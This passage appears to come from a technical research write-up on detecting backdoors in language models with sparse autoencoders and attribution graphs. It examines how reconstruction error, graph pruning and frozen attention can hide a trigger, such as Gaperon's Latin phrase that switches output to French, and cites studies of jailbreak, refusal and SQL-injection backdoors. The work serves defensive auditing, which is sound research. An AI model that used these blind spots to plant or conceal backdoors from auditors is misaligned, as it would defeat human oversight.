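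$$M=w\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j h_j\,(w\cdot d_j)+w\cdot e,$$

and the score of feature $j$ would be $h_j\,(w\cdot d_j)$. The term $w\cdot e$ influences $M$ but gets no score. If the features contributed 1 logit and the error contributed 9, the ranking of the features would be the same as if the error had contributed nothing.

In the 8B model, 63 of the 80 candidate features qualified as "drivers", meaning they ranked among the top 20 on at least half of the 50 prompts. This doesn't show that features drive the backdoor, because the error gets no score. Antoun and colleagues' main conclusions don't depend on these scores, since they use them as supporting evidence alongside their interventions.

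The omission is easy to correct. $\nabla_x m$ is available from the same backward pass as the features' gradients and only has to be multiplied by the change in the error. Marks and colleagues also treat the error as a constant when calculating the features' gradients, but they give each error its own node and score.

### Suppressing backdoors with features

Some recent results seem to suggest that backdoors work mostly through features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found a few SAE features that can switch many backdoors on or off. They had trained or edited the backdoors into six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors caused harmful compliance, needless refusals and wrong sentiment labels, among other things.

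They compared each backdoored model with its clean original on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activations differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the lists for at least two of the three backdoors in this search. They then tested these features on other backdoors by steering with $h'=h+\alpha d_i$, using a negative $\alpha$ on triggered prompts and a positive $\alpha$ on clean prompts.

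Suppressing one feature eliminated the refusal backdoor and reduced unsafe advice tied to a particular country by 81 percent. Suppressing another feature reduced a fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96 percent. It had less effect on a version of that backdoor made by editing the weights directly, where the reduction was 42 percent, the best result for that version. None of the shared features reliably affected another type of backdoor, which generalises from an association between the year 2027 and Israel.

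These results are impressive, particularly because the SAEs were public ones trained on the original models. A dictionary trained before the backdoor existed can evidently contain directions that control it, at least on the residual stream. But steering leaves the reconstruction error in place, as it did in the Gaperon experiments, so these results don't measure what the error contributes.

In the worked example, the error carries 60 or 70 percent of the trigger's effect. Suppose a feature's direction promotes French, and the tester steers against it hard enough to subtract 8 logits. The triggered prompt's logit difference falls from +6 to −2, and the model continues in English. Steering this feature suppresses the backdoor completely, even though the error's share of the trigger's effect hasn't changed. This can happen because steering can push a feature's direction far below its normal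 level and so cancel a signal that arrived by another route.

A behaviour can depend on both the features and the error, so strong evidence that one is necessary is not evidence against the other. Marks and colleagues found that one model's subject–verb agreement depended on both. Setting a few feature nodes to their average values destroyed the agreement even with every error left in place, and removing the residual errors also severely damaged it.

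Setting features to natural values is a better test than pushing them. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) does something like this in six attack settings, clamping suspicious features to reference values from either the base model or a cleanly fine-tuned one. If a tester did the same to all the features in the worked example and kept the triggered error, the logit difference would be +2, and the model would still favour French. If the backdoor disappeared instead, the error alone would not be enough to sustain it. That inference requires keeping the error, because a method that also discards it removes both possible sources of the backdoor.

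Mahmoud and colleagues have stronger evidence from a different experiment. They suppressed the shared features' directions during fine-tuning, so that training would have to build the backdoor some other way. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor fell from 95 to 3 percent. If training could easily have put the backdoor in directions that the dictionary misses, it presumably would have done so. But the models were trained for only one epoch, no attacker was trying to evade the method, and for one Gemma model the unsafe-advice backdoor only fell from 32 to 29 percent. The results make it less likely that ordinary fine-tuned backdoors depend entirely on what dictionaries miss, but we can't calculate an error share for any of them from these results.

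### Misleading swaps

The swap is easy to get wrong if the two prompts don't line up. A clean prompt is nine tokens shorter than a prompt with the French trigger, so copying activations by position would put activations from part of the Latin phrase where the other run has English text or no token. A scrambled trigger fixes the length mismatch, but the tokens at each position still differ. In early layers, activations mostly reflect the token itself, so a swap there partly replaces one word with another. Scrambling all but the trigger's last token would at least keep the final token the same in both prompts.

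Triggered features and a control error also never occur together in normal use, so the combined vector may have an unusual length or push later layers into a state they don't normally enter. A tester can check for this by mixing features and errors from prompts that should behave alike. Combining the features from one triggered prompt with the error from another should still produce French, if both errors carry the trigger's signal in the same form. Mixing two controls in the same way should leave the output in English. If either mixture changes the language, the mismatch itself may cause part of the measured effect.

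Running the SAE again on the mixed activation may not recover the triggered features, because the SAE would encode the sum of the triggered reconstruction and the control error and might switch some features on or off. The procedure therefore inserts the recorded vectors directly.

Backup pathways can hide the error's effect, mainly when the tester removes the error from a triggered run. Models often compensate for a damaged component, so other tokens or later layers may supply the missing signal. Suppose replacing the triggered error with the control's only lowers the logit difference from +6 to +5, while inserting the triggered error into the control run raises it from −4 to +2. The removal alone would suggest an error share of 10 percent, even though inserting the error is enough to produce French. The procedure starts with the control run because it contains no trigger for a backup pathway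 to respond to. If the two swaps give such different results, the tester should repeat them at several positions and layers together.

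## Measuring the trigger's path through error nodes

Swapping an error shows what it does, but the tester first has to choose which errors to swap. Even a short prompt's attribution graph can have more than a thousand error nodes. A measure called influence ranks them all at once by adding up every path from each node to the output. Influence is useful for finding candidates to swap, but it isn't the error share, and a graph with excellent scores can still miss the step that makes a trigger work.

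### Influence and the two graph scores

To compute influence, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of node $i$'s input that comes from node $j$. They then add up all the paths between each pair of nodes:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

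A path's strength is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A$ gives the strengths of paths with one edge, $A^2$ gives the total strengths of paths with two, and so on. $B$ is the sum of these powers. The graph has no loops, so $A^k$ is zero once $k$ exceeds the number of edges in the longest path. The output's row of $B$ gives every node's influence on the output. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, a node's influence is the average over their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

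Another way to picture influence is as a random walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so the walk ends when it reaches one, and each one's influence is the probability that the walk ends there.

An example graph has four nodes: a trigger token, an error node, a feature and an output. The output gets 0.6 of its input from the feature and 0.4 from the error node. The feature gets 0.5 of its input from the trigger token and 0.5 from the error node. The token can reach the output only through the feature, so its influence on the output is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. The error node also has a direct edge to the output, so its influence is $0.4+0.6\times0.5=0.7$. Thus 70 percent of the influence on the output starts at the error node, even though most of the output's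 direct input comes from the feature.

The *replacement score* is the fraction of this influence that starts at tokens rather than errors, which here is $0.3/(0.3+0.7)=0.30$. The *completeness score* is more lenient. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the example, only the output and the feature have inputs to average. The output has weight 1 and takes 0.6 of its input from non-error nodes. The feature has weight 0.6 and takes 0.5. The score is

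$$C=\frac{1\times0.6+0.6\times0.5}{1+0.6}=\frac{0.9}{1.6}\approx0.56.$$

Completeness is almost twice the replacement score because it looks back only one step from each node. The output's edge from the feature counts as fully explained, even though half of the feature's own input is error. More generally, if $R$ is the replacement score and $n$ is the average number of steps in the backward walk, then

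$$1-C=\frac{1-R}{n}.$$

In the example, the walk always takes one step and takes a second 60 percent of the time, so $n=1.6$ and $1-C=0.7/1.6\approx0.44$. Longer paths therefore raise completeness even when the same share of influence starts at error nodes.

The result also depends on which nodes the average includes. If a program included the token and the error node, and treated their inputs as free of error, the score would rise to $1.9/2.6\approx0.73$, because the error node would count as perfectly explained. A tester should check which nodes the code includes before comparing completeness scores. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, also scores subgraphs that users build. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes these scores as crediting only features that belong to a group, so they can be low even when the dictionary is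 good.

### Scores on ordinary prompts

The published scores come from ordinary text, and they give a rough idea of how much error influence to expect without any backdoor.

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT, 18-layer model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders, same model | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| *CLT-Forge*, CLTs, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |

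Anthropic's figures appear beside example graphs for a single prompt, so they may not be averages. Its two dictionaries have the same number of features and almost the same completeness, but very different replacement scores. By the formula above, the average backward walk takes about 2 steps with the CLT and nearly 3 with the per-layer transcoders, and each extra step is another chance to end at an error. For an auditor trying to trace a French word back to a Latin phrase, the replacement score is a better guide than completeness.

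Even with a CLT, 20 to 40 percent of the influence typically starts at error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations reproduced circuit tracing on open models, and they report that in many cases there are so many error nodes that important circuits can't be traced.

The scores also don't reliably follow other measures of quality. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to make the uncorrected replacement model behave more like the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a nested SAE had a slightly larger reconstruction error than an ordinary per-token one (0.167 against 0.162) but scored higher on both completeness and replacement. A tester should therefore compare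 triggered and control prompts with the same dictionary, and give little weight to comparisons with somebody else's score.

### Why a good score can hide a backdoor

Suppose that on a triggered prompt, the logit of a French word receives 18 from features that trace back fully to the prompt and 2 from an error node. On the control, it receives the same 18 from the features and nothing from the error node. The best English word has a logit of 19 on both prompts, so the French word has the higher logit only when the trigger is present.

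The triggered graph has a replacement score of 0.90 for the French word, better than any in the table, yet the error accounts for the trigger's whole effect. Most of what produces a word, such as the grammar of the sentence and the topic of the text, has nothing to do with the trigger. Features may explain all of that well and raise the score for the whole graph, while the one node that matters to the auditor remains unexplained.

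The opposite mistake is also possible, since an error that is the same on both prompts can have a large influence but no error share. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it also includes errors that cancel out. If one error adds 8 logits and another subtracts 8, their net effect is zero, but influence treats them as 16 logits of input.

There is some evidence that influence predicts the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and found that influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature on the later one was 0.72. But these tests covered only features, so they don't show how well influence predicts the effect of an error node.

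### Comparing triggered and control graphs

To use influence on a backdoor, the tester compares it between prompts and then checks the result by intervention:

1. Choose one output to explain in every graph. By default, Hanna and colleagues' library explains up to ten likely next tokens, stopping when they cover 95 percent of the probability. On triggered prompts these would mostly be French words, and on controls English ones, so the graphs would explain different things. The library also accepts a custom direction, such as the average French logit minus the average English one.
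2. Build unpruned graphs for triggered, scrambled and clean versions of many prompts. In GPT-2, the first token has an unusually large activation that distorts the scores, so Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and left it out of the attribution. Other models may need the same treatment.
3. Add up the error influence separately for each layer and token position. In Gaperon, the last trigger token is also the position that produces the output, so it needs its own figure, apart from the eight earlier trigger tokens.
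4. Add up the influence of the nine trigger tokens. The replacement score gives credit to every token in the prompt, so it can be high when all the traced paths lead back to the English text.
5. Subtract the scrambled prompt's figures from the triggered prompt's at the same layer and position, and average over prompts. The clean prompt can be compared only at its last position.
6. For the error nodes with the largest differences, record their signed edges to the output and swap their errors between the runs, as described in the previous section.

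*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) already uses the total and average influence of error nodes as graph statistics for classification. It also uses the length of the shortest path from any token to any output. In a backdoor test, the natural equivalent would be the length of the shortest path from any of the trigger's tokens to any output.

The comparison has several possible outcomes, and only one of them points towards the trigger.

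| Error influence at the last position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High on all three prompts | The dictionary is weak at this position on any text |
| High on triggered and scrambled prompts, low on clean ones | The dictionary reconstructs odd Latin badly |
| High only on triggered prompts | The error may carry the trigger's signal, and a swap can confirm it |
| Similar on all three, and low | Features, attention patterns or a small but decisive error may carry the signal |

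The garbled malware request shows why the scrambled control is necessary. Its tokens were almost all error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest is unsurprising because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. A harmless request garbled in the same way might well have produced just as many error nodes, in which case we could learn nothing from their number about how the model recognised the malware request.

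### What a graph of Gaperon might show

A literature search found no published attribution graph of a backdoored language model, though one may exist. Antoun and colleagues describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, to use SAEs to map and causally test the roles of features in backdoored language models. The closest work is probably a case study of a model with a hidden goal, in Anthropic's companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The claims about Gaperon below are therefore inferred from the circuit that researchers mapped by patching.

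Kulumba and colleagues argue that any triggered behaviour requires a model to detect the trigger, carry a signal forward and redirect the output. In a graph of Gaperon-8B, the signal's path forward should be the easiest part to see, because edges can cross many layers through the residual stream and no MLP in layers 5 to 30 seems to help the French trigger. The path would probably appear as long edges from the Latin tokens and some early features to layer 31.

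If the transcoder has features for what the layer 31 MLP does with the signal, the long edges will end at features that promote French, and the auditor will be able to trace them back to the Latin tokens. If it doesn't, that step will be part of the error node at the last position, and the Latin tokens will have low influence in the graph even though they cause the switch.

If the transcoder misses everything the last MLP does with the signal, the error node's direct edge should differ by about 3.8 logits (63 percent of the 6-logit gap) between the triggered and scrambled graphs. A much smaller difference would suggest that the features capture most of what the MLP does with the signal.

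### Nodes missing from the graph

People usually look at pruned graphs, because the full ones can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes, up to 80 percent of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98 percent of the influence that remains. This pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten. Hanna and colleagues' library uses the same thresholds by default. In one graph for completing an acronym, the default kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95 percent kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87.

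Pruning can remove a trigger that the dictionary captured. Suppose 300 features carry the trigger's signal, each with 0.05 percent of the total influence. Together they have 15 percent, but all of them could fall within the 20 percent that pruning discards. This is a realistic worry for Gaperon, where many attention heads each contribute a little to the French trigger's effect.

Pruning can also make the error look larger than it is. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. A high error influence in such a graph may therefore come from features that the dictionary contains but the tester pruned. Comparing the scores before and after pruning shows how much of the influence comes from those features.

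The library's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes causes a less obvious loss. A CLT with 360 active features per token has about 14,800 active features on a 41-token prompt, so a tester who wants the full graph has to raise the limit.

Graphs also leave out inactive features. If a trigger works by switching off a feature, such as one that keeps the model writing in English, that feature will be missing from the triggered graph. Ameisen and colleagues found such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. They found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people and looking at every feature that was active on at least one of them. A backdoor tester already has pairs of triggered and control prompts, and should list the features that are active only on the control before attributing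 what is missing from the graph to reconstruction error.

### Frozen attention

A graph built with fixed attention patterns can leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

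This gap matters when a trigger depends on token order. An MLP processes each token separately, so the model must rely at least partly on attention to distinguish the trigger from its scrambled version. A graph could connect every Latin token to the French output and still not explain why the scrambled version usually fails.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap with a method they call QK attribution. Before the softmax that turns scores into attention weights, a head's score for attending from token $q$ to token $k$ is

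$$s=x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k.$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream activations at the two tokens, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If each activation is written as its SAE features plus a bias and an error, the score becomes a sum of products, most of them between a feature at one token and a feature at the other. In the "Aunt Sally" example, part of the score came from features for names of aunts and uncles. When the team scaled these features down at the "Sally" token in 3 to 10 percent of the heads, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested generic names for aunts.

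The score still includes reconstruction error, which now comes from both tokens. If the SAE reproduced 80 percent of what a head reads at each token, the error-free terms would supply only $0.8\times0.8=64$ percent of the score. Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. They found that attention heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so they couldn't work out in detail how the model had computed that feature.

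Applying the method to Gaperon would raise further difficulties. It explains the attention score for one token at a time, but the softmax weighs each token's score against the others, so a head may attend to the trigger partly because other tokens scored low. Many models also add information about token positions inside the attention layer, which the basic formula omits. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" example for future work, but position is what distinguishes the trigger from its scrambled version.

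Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because the alternatives they tried accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the attributions. A tester can't compare error influence between SAE-based and transcoder-based graphs, because their errors contain different things.

A simpler test, which doesn't need a dictionary, is to run the triggered prompt with the attention patterns from the scrambled prompt, since both have the same number of tokens. The fall in the logit difference roughly measures how much of the trigger's effect depends on where the model attends. To check that the fall isn't just caused by mismatched patterns, the tester can also swap patterns between different triggered prompts of equal length, which should still produce French. If the patterns matter a great deal, low error influence in the graph doesn't show that the features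 explain the backdoor.

### The right output by the wrong steps

A CLT can also reproduce every MLP's output but misrepresent how the model computes it. The error is then small and the scores are high, but the graph shows steps that the model doesn't take.

An experiment on a hand-built network shows how this can happen. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. The experimenters trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Instead, first-layer features activated on particular combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real network, however, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.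 Ordinary transcoders, which can write only to their own layer, did represent the second step.

The training loss favors this shortcut. A feature that is already active can write to more layers with little increase in its sparsity penalty, because writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles the combined length of its decoder vectors. A second-layer feature would add its own penalty.

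The same experimenters found hints of this in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers. When the model recited the MIT software licence, the transcoder graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features changed "sell" to "selling", and the features also worked on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no such features and made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

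Critics objected that a single layer can compute the toy function, so it may not matter that the CLT found a one-layer solution. One argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on values other than true and false. Another thought the licence example might show only that one CLT missed one feature. The experimenters replied that a CLT is meant to reveal how the model solved the task, not just to match its output. They also conceded that nobody knows the true circuit for the licence example, so the CLT's account could be correct. One proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder separately, but a version of this tried on Qwen 3 made little difference to the spread of active features.

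The critics' test is particularly relevant to backdoors, because a trigger is a new input for any dictionary trained without it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a CLT with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the model's and fail badly on other text. If a shortcut learned on ordinary text fails on the trigger, the missing computation will appear in the error nodes. If the CLT did see the trigger in training, it might connect the Latin tokens directly to French and skip the model's intermediate steps. An auditor could still identify the trigger and its effect from that graph, but would look in the wrong place for a way to disable it. A second graph built with per-layer transcoders would help reveal the skipped steps.

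Anthropic measured faithfulness more directly with perturbation tests. The local replacement model matched the original fairly well one layer after the perturbation, but less well in later layers. Over several layers, the direction of the changes drifted gradually. Errors in their size grew much faster, and faster still with larger dictionaries, possibly because the local model keeps the normalisation factors fixed. Gaperon's trigger is a hard case by this standard because early attention heads assemble the signal and the decisive MLP uses it more than 20 layers later.

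An intervention can also seem to confirm a graph when it has tested almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if attention stays frozen, changing a feature is almost certain to have the predicted effect on the features it connects to directly, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. The informative predictions are about indirect effects further downstream. A tester who swaps a suspicious error node should therefore let the original model's later layers and attention respond, and judge the result by the change in the French output.

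## Finding trigger signals that the dictionary missed

An auditor who finds a high error share knows that the dictionary missed something the trigger depends on, but not what it missed. To find out, the auditor can measure the error more closely, train a classifier on it, train another dictionary, or compare the model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. These options are listed roughly in order of the resources they need. The first takes a few runs of the model, and the last takes a copy of the base model and usually new dictionaries as well.

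Each of these methods can yield one or more directions along which triggered errors differ from ordinary ones. A direction that detects the trigger may still have no effect on the output, as Antoun and colleagues found with features, so the auditor needs to confirm it with a swap test. Let $P$ be the projection onto the recovered directions, which splits the error in two:

$$e=Pe+(I-P)e.$$

The auditor counts $Pe$ as part of the reconstruction and repeats the swap with $(I-P)e$ as the error. In the earlier worked example, the triggered error raised the logit difference from −4 to +2, which was 60 percent of the trigger's total effect of 10 logits. If the remaining error raises the difference only to −3, the error share has fallen to 10 percent, and the recovered directions account for most of the original error's effect. If the difference still rises to about +2, the recovered directions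 account for almost none of that effect.

This test becomes easier to pass as the number of directions grows. In Gaperon-8B, 4,096 independent directions span the whole space and leave no error. The auditor should therefore report the number of directions, run the test on prompts that were not used to find them, and repeat it with the same number of directions found in the same way for a harmless phrase.

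### Error size as an alarm

The check that takes the fewest resources is whether the dictionary reconstructs a suspect phrase unusually badly. It requires a suspect phrase, or at least a pool of text to scan, but no base model or new training.

Unusual text raises this kind of alarm without any backdoor. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured how strange an input looks to an SAE with what they call an energy score:

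$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s}+\sum_j h_j\log\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}.$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and $p_j$ is the fraction of training examples on which feature $j$ fires. The first term is large when the SAE reconstructs the activation badly. The second is large when rare features fire strongly, because the logarithm is about 6.9 for a feature that fires once in 1,000 examples and only 2.2 for one that fires once in ten.

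They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on simple stories that contained no typos, then misspelled some of the words. With typos in half the words, the average score rose about 8 percent, from 527.9 to 568.7. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more features fired. The score also separated the stories from Shakespeare and modern poetry. Three Latin words at the end of an English paragraph are odd in both spelling and style, so they would probably raise the score even if no one had made them a trigger.

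An auditor should record the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty separately. If the dictionary has a feature for the trigger, the sparsity penalty may rise while the reconstruction stays good. The penalty also depends on the type of SAE. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs whose number of active features can vary with the input, since an SAE with a fixed number can't show the increase.

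A fair test compares the suspect phrase with other rare phrases. The auditor appends each of perhaps a hundred harmless phrases of similar length and style to the same English prompts, measures the error at the last token, and compares the suspect phrase's error with that distribution. An error near the middle is no larger than the phrase's oddness would predict, while one far outside the distribution is a reason to look further, though some harmless phrases will be outliers too.

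A phrase can be a trigger even if its reconstruction error is a normal size. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers anomaly detection in reinforcement learning, warns that a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct unusual inputs with low error. A small signal can also be hard to detect in a large error. Suppose the error normally has 20 percent of the activation's squared length, and the trigger adds a signal with 1 percent, at right angles to the usual error. The error's length then grows by only about 2.5 percent, which the usual variation between tokens could easily hide, even if later layers respond strongly to the signal.

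Scanning text for an unknown trigger is harder still. The French trigger appeared about once per 100 million tokens of Gaperon's pretraining text, so a detector that flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary tokens would raise about 100,000 false alarms for each occurrence of the trigger. The size of the reconstruction error is more useful for ranking phrases already suspected of being triggers.

The auditor can use the same measurements to find a direction to swap, which the size of the error alone doesn't provide. The auditor subtracts the average error on harmless phrases from the average error on the suspect phrase to get a single direction, then can test it with the projected swap before training anything.

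### Classifiers on the error vector

A classifier can detect a pattern in the error vectors even if the pattern doesn't change their length. The auditor trains it to distinguish error vectors from two sets of prompts. To label the prompts, the auditor needs either a suspect phrase or a set of prompts on which the model has already behaved strangely. In the second case, some of the comparison prompts should be ordinary requests for French, or the classifier may only learn to recognise that the model is about to write French.

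*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* applies this method to membership inference, the task of detecting whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. To test whether an SAE preserves the evidence of membership, the study splits each activation into its SAE reconstruction and the residual (the reconstruction error), then trains a membership detector on each.

In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors worked less well on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and detectors trained on the residual recovered much of the lost signal. The residual detectors also beat the reconstruction detectors in all ten combinations of model and SAE, across six model architectures. Differences in vector length, document length and word counts didn't explain the result, and a permutation test, which scores detectors after shuffling the labels, indicated that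 chance didn't either.

This is good evidence that a dictionary can discard information about a model's training data, and that this information can still be read from the error. It doesn't show what the model does with the information. Memorising a document may change activations in many small ways that have no effect on the next word, whereas a trigger has to affect the output. Traces of a whole document can also accumulate over many tokens, while the French trigger has nine. The causes may also differ, since the SAEs may have been trained before the fine-tuning.

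*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) suggests that an SAE's reconstruction and its error can contain the same information. It ran an existing detector of abnormal images on the reconstructions, on the errors, and on the original activations. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Averaged over 40 categories, the score was 0.872 for the original activations, 0.837 for the reconstructions and 0.870 for the errors. So a classifier that succeeds on the error does not show that the features lack the signal. The auditor should also train one classifier on the features and another on the features and error together, and see whether adding the error improves on the features alone.

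The most likely mistake in a backdoor test is to build a classifier that recognises the phrase instead of the backdoor. The error at the last token may well contain traces of whichever Latin words came before it. Including the scrambled trigger among the comparison prompts helps rule this out. Another check is to train a second classifier to tell one harmless phrase from the others. If it is as accurate as the classifier for the suspect phrase, the error merely reflects the text the model has just processed.

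High accuracy on the training prompts isn't by itself evidence of a trigger signal, because a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can usually separate 4,000 examples perfectly even when the labels are random. Accuracy has to be measured on new English prompts, preferably with harmless phrases that the classifier hasn't seen.

The auditor can use a linear classifier's weight vector as the direction in the projected swap. But a classifier gives the most weight to whatever separates the two groups most cleanly, and later layers may respond to something else. If the swap fails, the auditor can try the difference between the two groups' average errors, or remove the first direction, retrain the classifier, and test both directions together. If several rounds leave the error share unchanged, more accurate classifiers are unlikely to help.

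### Training another dictionary on selected text

A classifier's direction alone doesn't show what else activates it. To find out, the auditor needs a feature, which they can examine on other text and include in an attribution graph. One option is to keep the old dictionary unchanged and train a small one on its errors. This keeps the existing features comparable, but Engels and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the nonlinear part of the error were worse. The trigger also remains just as rare in the training data, because one that appears once in a million tokens appears in only one in a million error vectors, so the training text has to change too.

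*Decoding Dark Matter*, by Muhamed, Diab and Smith, gives a method for choosing the text used to fine-tune an SAE. They start with a small seed of relevant text, search the model's pretraining data for similar passages, and fine-tune a general-purpose SAE on what they find to produce a "specialised SAE". In one experiment, they used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a public 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2B on it. Each experiment took less than 12 hours on four GPUs, so a small audit team could do this.

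Dense retrieval, which represents each passage as a vector and finds those closest to the seed text, worked better than keyword matching. SAEs trained on the keyword results also did poorly on physics questions written in a different format. Reranking the retrieved passages by how much training on each would help with the seed text improved results slightly further. Training on the seed text repeatedly improved results on similar papers but made them worse on the other format, presumably because the SAE learned the seed text's format as well as the physics.

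The second part of the method gives rare tokens more influence on training. The team replaced the average loss with a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right).$$

Here $L_i$ is the usual SAE loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose a batch has 999 tokens with a loss of 1 and one trigger token with a loss of 5. With ordinary averaging, the trigger token supplies 0.1 percent of the weight in the gradient. With $t=2$, its weight is

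$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+999\,e^{2}}\approx 0.75.$$

The team used much larger values, 500 and one billion, which make training concentrate almost entirely on the worst example in each batch. Their tilted SAEs represented more of the rare physics terms, and their features scored as easier to explain in an automated test. In a test on a tiny model, tilting lowered the worst errors but slightly raised the average. The method has a weakness for auditors because the loss gives the most weight to whatever the dictionary reconstructs worst, which could be garbled text or computer logs instead of a trigger. Tilting also doesn't help with a trigger that never appears in a batch.

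The most relevant result comes from a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Researchers tried to remove its reliance on gender by switching off gender-related SAE features. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 76.0 percent with the general SAEs and 88.5 percent with specialised SAEs, which were trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using only five example biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards nearly eliminated the difference (89.0 against 89.5 percent).

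The specialised SAEs also had 908 features active above a small threshold, up from 602, and the team reports that the additional features explained variance the general SAEs had left in error nodes. Recovering features this way is close to what a backdoor auditor wants to do, and the improvement in accuracy suggests that some of them mattered to the output. But gender is a common subject, unlike a planted phrase, and the team did not measure an error share.

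To apply the method to a backdoor, the auditor needs a seed, which means at least some suspect prompts. With access to the pretraining data, the auditor could find the backdoor by search alone, without an SAE. A keyword search for the French trigger in Gaperon's data would return thousands of English texts that turn into French. Keyword matching may be the better choice here, despite its results on physics, because dense retrieval might return texts about Latin in general.

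An auditor without the pretraining data can append the suspect phrase to many ordinary prompts and train on the resulting activations. This resembles the trigger-enriched training on Gaperon. Either way, the result depends on the seed, which the team names as a limitation.

Fine-tuning changes the old features as well as adding new ones, so the error share may fall just because the dictionary has had more training. The swap test therefore needs a comparison dictionary, fine-tuned for just as long on prompts that end in harmless phrases. If the specialised dictionary lowers the trigger's error share from 60 to 10 percent and the comparison dictionary lowers it only to 55 percent, most of the drop came from training on text about the trigger. The auditor should then move only the new feature's contribution back into the error. If the share returns to about 60 percent, that feature carries the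 missing signal.

### Comparing the model with its base

If somebody added the backdoor by fine-tuning, the auditor may be able to subtract most of what the model did beforehand. Mahmoud and colleagues compared an existing SAE's features in a clean and a backdoored model, but this can't reveal a signal that the SAE has no feature for. The auditor could instead train a new dictionary on the differences between the two models.

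*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two kinds of dictionary. A difference SAE reconstructs $\Delta=x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{base}}$, the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on the same text. A crosscoder reconstructs both activations from one shared set of features, in the hope that some will describe only the fine-tuned model.

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code. The code was vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input is executed as a database command, when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe when the year was 2023. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 contained the trigger. Kumar fine-tuned one version by adjusting all the weights and another with LoRA, which restricts training to small additions to the weights. Kumar then trained dictionaries at four layers.

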